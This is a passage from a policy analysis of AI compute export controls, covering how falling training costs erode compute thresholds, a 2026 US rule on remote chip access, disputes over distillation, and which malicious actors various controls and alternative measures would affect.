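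Export controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a third country passes it on, and stop a banned buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Engineers have suggested chips that report what they are doing or need a renewable digital licence to run, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites a survey which found that most enforcement methods are still policy proposals rather than designs that could be built. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also warns that governments might use these methods to watch legitimate research or hold back commercial rivals, and that a remote off switch could deter even allies from buying the chips.

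### How long a threshold keeps an actor out

All these rules operate while AI gets cheaper to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process in one line:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on compute, f_h converts money into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the model's performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Pilz and his coauthors derive two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford any given level of performance over time. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move ahead while others reach the level those spenders had before.

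A worked example shows what this means for a threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that these cost $200 million, which is about right at the chip rents assumed earlier. Pilz and colleagues report that chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months. Together these divide the cost by about 3.6 each year:

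2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 1.41 × 2.52 ≈ 3.6

The wait until an actor can afford the run is

years = log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(annual fall in cost)

Language models may improve faster than image classifiers did, so the last column uses Epoch AI's best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold a year.

| Actor's budget | Fall in cost needed | Wait if needs halve every nine months | Wait if needs fall tenfold a year |
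|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20-fold | 2.4 years | 1.1 years |
| $1 million | 200-fold | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| $100,000 | 2,000-fold | 6.0 years | 2.9 years |

Price, not law, keeps these actors from acquiring this capability. A rule that applies at 10²⁶ operations stops covering it almost at once, because after nine months the same training takes half as many operations. By the time an actor with $10 million can afford the run, it takes about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. If a regulator kept lowering the threshold, the rule would soon apply to thousands of ordinary firms, because a run of 10²⁴ operations costs only about $2 million today.

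After the same 2.4 years, a developer that still spends $200 million can train a model equivalent to one that would cost $4 billion now. If it also doubles its spending every two years, as large developers had been doing when Pilz and colleagues wrote, its lead grows further.

Thresholds are more useful for choosing whom to supervise. The biggest spenders usually reach a dangerous capability first, so Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing them addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time. An armed group will never come near 10²⁵ operations, but the company whose model it downloads probably will, and the European rule applies to that company. This seems the best argument for thresholds, because a few developers decide what to release and so determine what thousands of others can get.

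Controls on computing power fail for small specialised models. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train. Renting that much compute would cost about $200 at the prices in the example. Models of this kind could matter for biological weapons, and even the strictest proposed threshold is a hundred times too high to cover such a training run.

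### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were barred from buying. In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that giving someone remote access to computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese developers therefore used Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) announced a rule, which took effect on 19 November, to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments.

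According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those for American-owned operators, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

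"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Renting that many for a year would cost $10 million to $20 million, which almost no gang or armed group could afford. At the speed assumed in the worked example, 760 chips would take about fifteen years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. A customer below the threshold therefore can't build a frontier model with rented chips, but it can fine-tune and run existing ones.

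The rule may slow the best-known suppliers of open models. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the company expect the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 in November and may now have to wait until early 2027 or later. Unnamed sources made these forecasts one week after the rule took effect. But Asian data centres were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October. Both suggest that Chinese demand was leaving the market.

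In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design makes the model as good as others three or four times its size. If so, Z.ai made up for missing chips with a better algorithm, as we would expect from the access effect.

#### The dispute over distillation

A developer short of chips can also save compute by training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3, and of repeatedly changing its means of access to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand.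 Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*.

The parties can dispute the rules as well as the facts. Kratsios accepts distillation in general but objects to covert copying, which uses the same method and differs in whether the developer gave permission and whether the customer hid what it was doing. The law on rented chips was also unclear. Morrison Foerster calls the US government's claims about the legality of earlier remote access "contestable", which is understandable because BIS had treated such access as exempt since 2009.

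Whoever is right, distillation limits what chip controls can achieve. The American company has already paid for the compute that produced the answers, and the copier gets part of the benefit for the price of a subscription. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, notes that Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little compute. The British and American testers found a wider gap between Kimi K3 and those systems on hacking.

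The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that developers can reduce this loss. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Chip controls and account controls support each other, because a developer short of chips has more reason to distil, and blocking distillation increases its need for chips. The two kinds of control also overlap in time, so nobody can yet tell how much each contributed to Z.ai's delay.

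### Which routes the controls affect

Chip controls most affect actors that try to build their own models. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so nearly every other state that wants to build a model depends on chips from abroad. A state that can't import them freely will build its model later, build a weaker one, or pay for domestic chips.

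Someone who rents a closed model uses chips in the developer's data centre, so they don't need a chip licence. A government can still cut off access to the model, as the United States did in June 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. A second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the limits on Mythos, and foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July with tighter safeguards. For a few weeks, the order denied two strong models to hospitals as well as criminals, but it didn't affect people using open models.

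Whoever downloads an open model needs chips only to run it, and how many depends on the number of agents. Suppose an eight-chip server can run 50 agents at once. A fraud ring with 50 agents needs one server, which it can rent almost anywhere. A secret police force that wants 10,000 agents to read a population's messages needs 200 servers, or 1,600 chips, about twice the limit in the November rule. Chip controls could therefore restrict mass surveillance and very large hacking campaigns, even when the model is free.

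Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it widely, and someone who distills one needs chips to train the copy. Chip controls make theft and distillation less useful to a state that wants AI on a national scale, but they hardly affect someone who wants a single copy for a small task.

The table shows the direct effect of chip controls on each actor.

| Actor | Building | Renting a closed model | Running an open model | Distilling or stealing |
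|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that can't freely import chips | Large: later and weaker models | None | Moderate if it needs thousands of agents | Moderate: training a copy or running it widely takes chips |
| State that can import chips | Small, unless suppliers cut it off | None | None | None |
| Criminal group | None: building costs too much | None | None at the usual scale | Small |
| Armed group | None: building costs too much | None | None | None: it lacks the staff to do either |
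| Lone attacker | None: building costs too much | None | None | None |

The large effect in the first row depends on enforcement. Buyers have used intermediaries, foreign subsidiaries and rented capacity to get around chip rules, and a government can pay far above the market price and wait months for delivery. But a government also needs far more chips than a gang, and a big cluster with its power supply is hard to hide. So evasion is more likely to reduce the effect than to remove it.

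Controls also encourage other countries to make the restricted technology themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation, where the United States could deny others the use of GPS. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was a US ally. They also note that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely gave up by 2000, because the software spread anyway. The encryption case is a good guide to controls on model weights, but chips are closer to satellites, since a rival needs years and a large industry to replace them.

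### What a delay is worth

Supporters of compute controls can accept most of the table and still want the controls, because slowing the Chinese developers of the leading open models also slows everyone who depends on those models.

This effect is easy to overstate. Suppose a developer's models are four months behind the best closed ones on the day of release. If it releases one every six months, its users are between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. If it releases one every twelve months, they are between four and sixteen months behind, or ten on average, which adds three months to the average delay. Users can also switch to another company's open model, so the added delay will be smaller unless the controls slow all the leading open developers together.

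A three-month delay can still reduce harm, but only if defenders use it. If the number of firms with a particular unrepaired flaw halves every three months, attackers who get a suitable model three months later will find half as many victims. Pilz and colleagues therefore want leading developers to tell governments early about dangerous capabilities, and to use their stronger models to build defences before weaker developers catch up. They warn that this may not work in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design. In such fields, they want governments to prepare early to restrict the capability itself.

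Fogelson and colleagues note that capabilities with an upper limit and those without one may call for opposite policies. Controls can only delay free models that plan raids well enough for an armed group, so governments would do better to prepare for them. In a contest between hackers and defenders, however, a state with less compute may stay behind for as long as the controls last.

Delay also hurts defenders, because hospitals and small security firms use open models and slower releases leave them with weaker tools. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same point about countries. If a state's enemies attack it with frontier models that an export order keeps its own defenders from using, the order helps the attackers. A chip rule that slows an open developer avoids this problem if defenders keep access to closed models, at least for those who can pay.

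### Measures aimed at other points

Most of the actors in the table never buy a chip, so governments and companies have to look for something else that they need.

Identity checks and account bans apply to people who rent closed models. They should work best against beginners in cybercrime and against lone attackers, who have little experience with false identities. They can also stop distillers, who have to send a great many queries. Organised criminals can buy access from resellers, and Boko Haram's AI units had outside help with their accounts, so bans mostly add to such groups' expenses. Stricter checks also push the more capable users towards open models and require companies to keep identity documents for hundreds of millions of innocent people, which would attract thieves.

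Staged release of weights affects the people whom account bans miss, especially criminals who run their own agents and states that adapt foreign models for surveillance. Because published weights cannot be recalled, Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter safety limits for open models than for closed ones. They add that a later fix to an open model helps only if users install it, which criminals will not do. One developer's caution achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model the same month. Staged release therefore works best when few companies can train strong open models, and chip controls could also help indirectly by keeping that number small.

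Limits on physical materials can affect armed groups and lone attackers who want explosives or unconventional weapons, because they still need the materials even if AI explains the procedure. In the European Union, shops must report suspicious purchases of some chemicals used to make explosives. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. These checks work whichever AI model the attacker used. They don't prevent fraud, hacking, or attacks with knives or cars, and a state can usually avoid them by supplying its own materials.

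Disrupting trainers and networks best fits what Juelich found in Nigeria. If a small number of Islamic State instructors taught commanders in several countries, arresting a few of those instructors could slow adoption in groups that no chip rule affects. Arresting people who resell AI accounts to criminals could also slow adoption. Disruption requires good intelligence and can backfire, as Israel's 1992 deportations did when they apparently put Hamas members in touch with Hezbollah's trainers. It doesn't help against a lone attacker who learns from a chatbot at home, and it would become less useful once enough members of a group can teach the others.

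A firm can strengthen its defences without knowing who the attacker is or where the model came from. Installing updates and using two-factor authentication make it harder for a teenager, a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service to break in. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation for security saved over $2 million per breach on average. Such organisations are probably better run in other ways too, so AI may not account for all of the saving. But the weakest organisations have the least money and staff to improve their defences, and a determined state can spend more on attacking one target than the target can spend on defence.

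These measures do little to protect people from attacks by their own government. A dissident can't repair the phone company's systems, and the police don't need to steal data when they can use the law or threats to make companies hand it over. Foreign suppliers can close a government's accounts, but the surveillance platform in Mali kept running on local models after Anthropic closed accounts there. Chip controls help somewhat against a state that wants to watch millions of people with thousands of AI agents, but a smaller state can follow a few hundred critics with a couple of servers.
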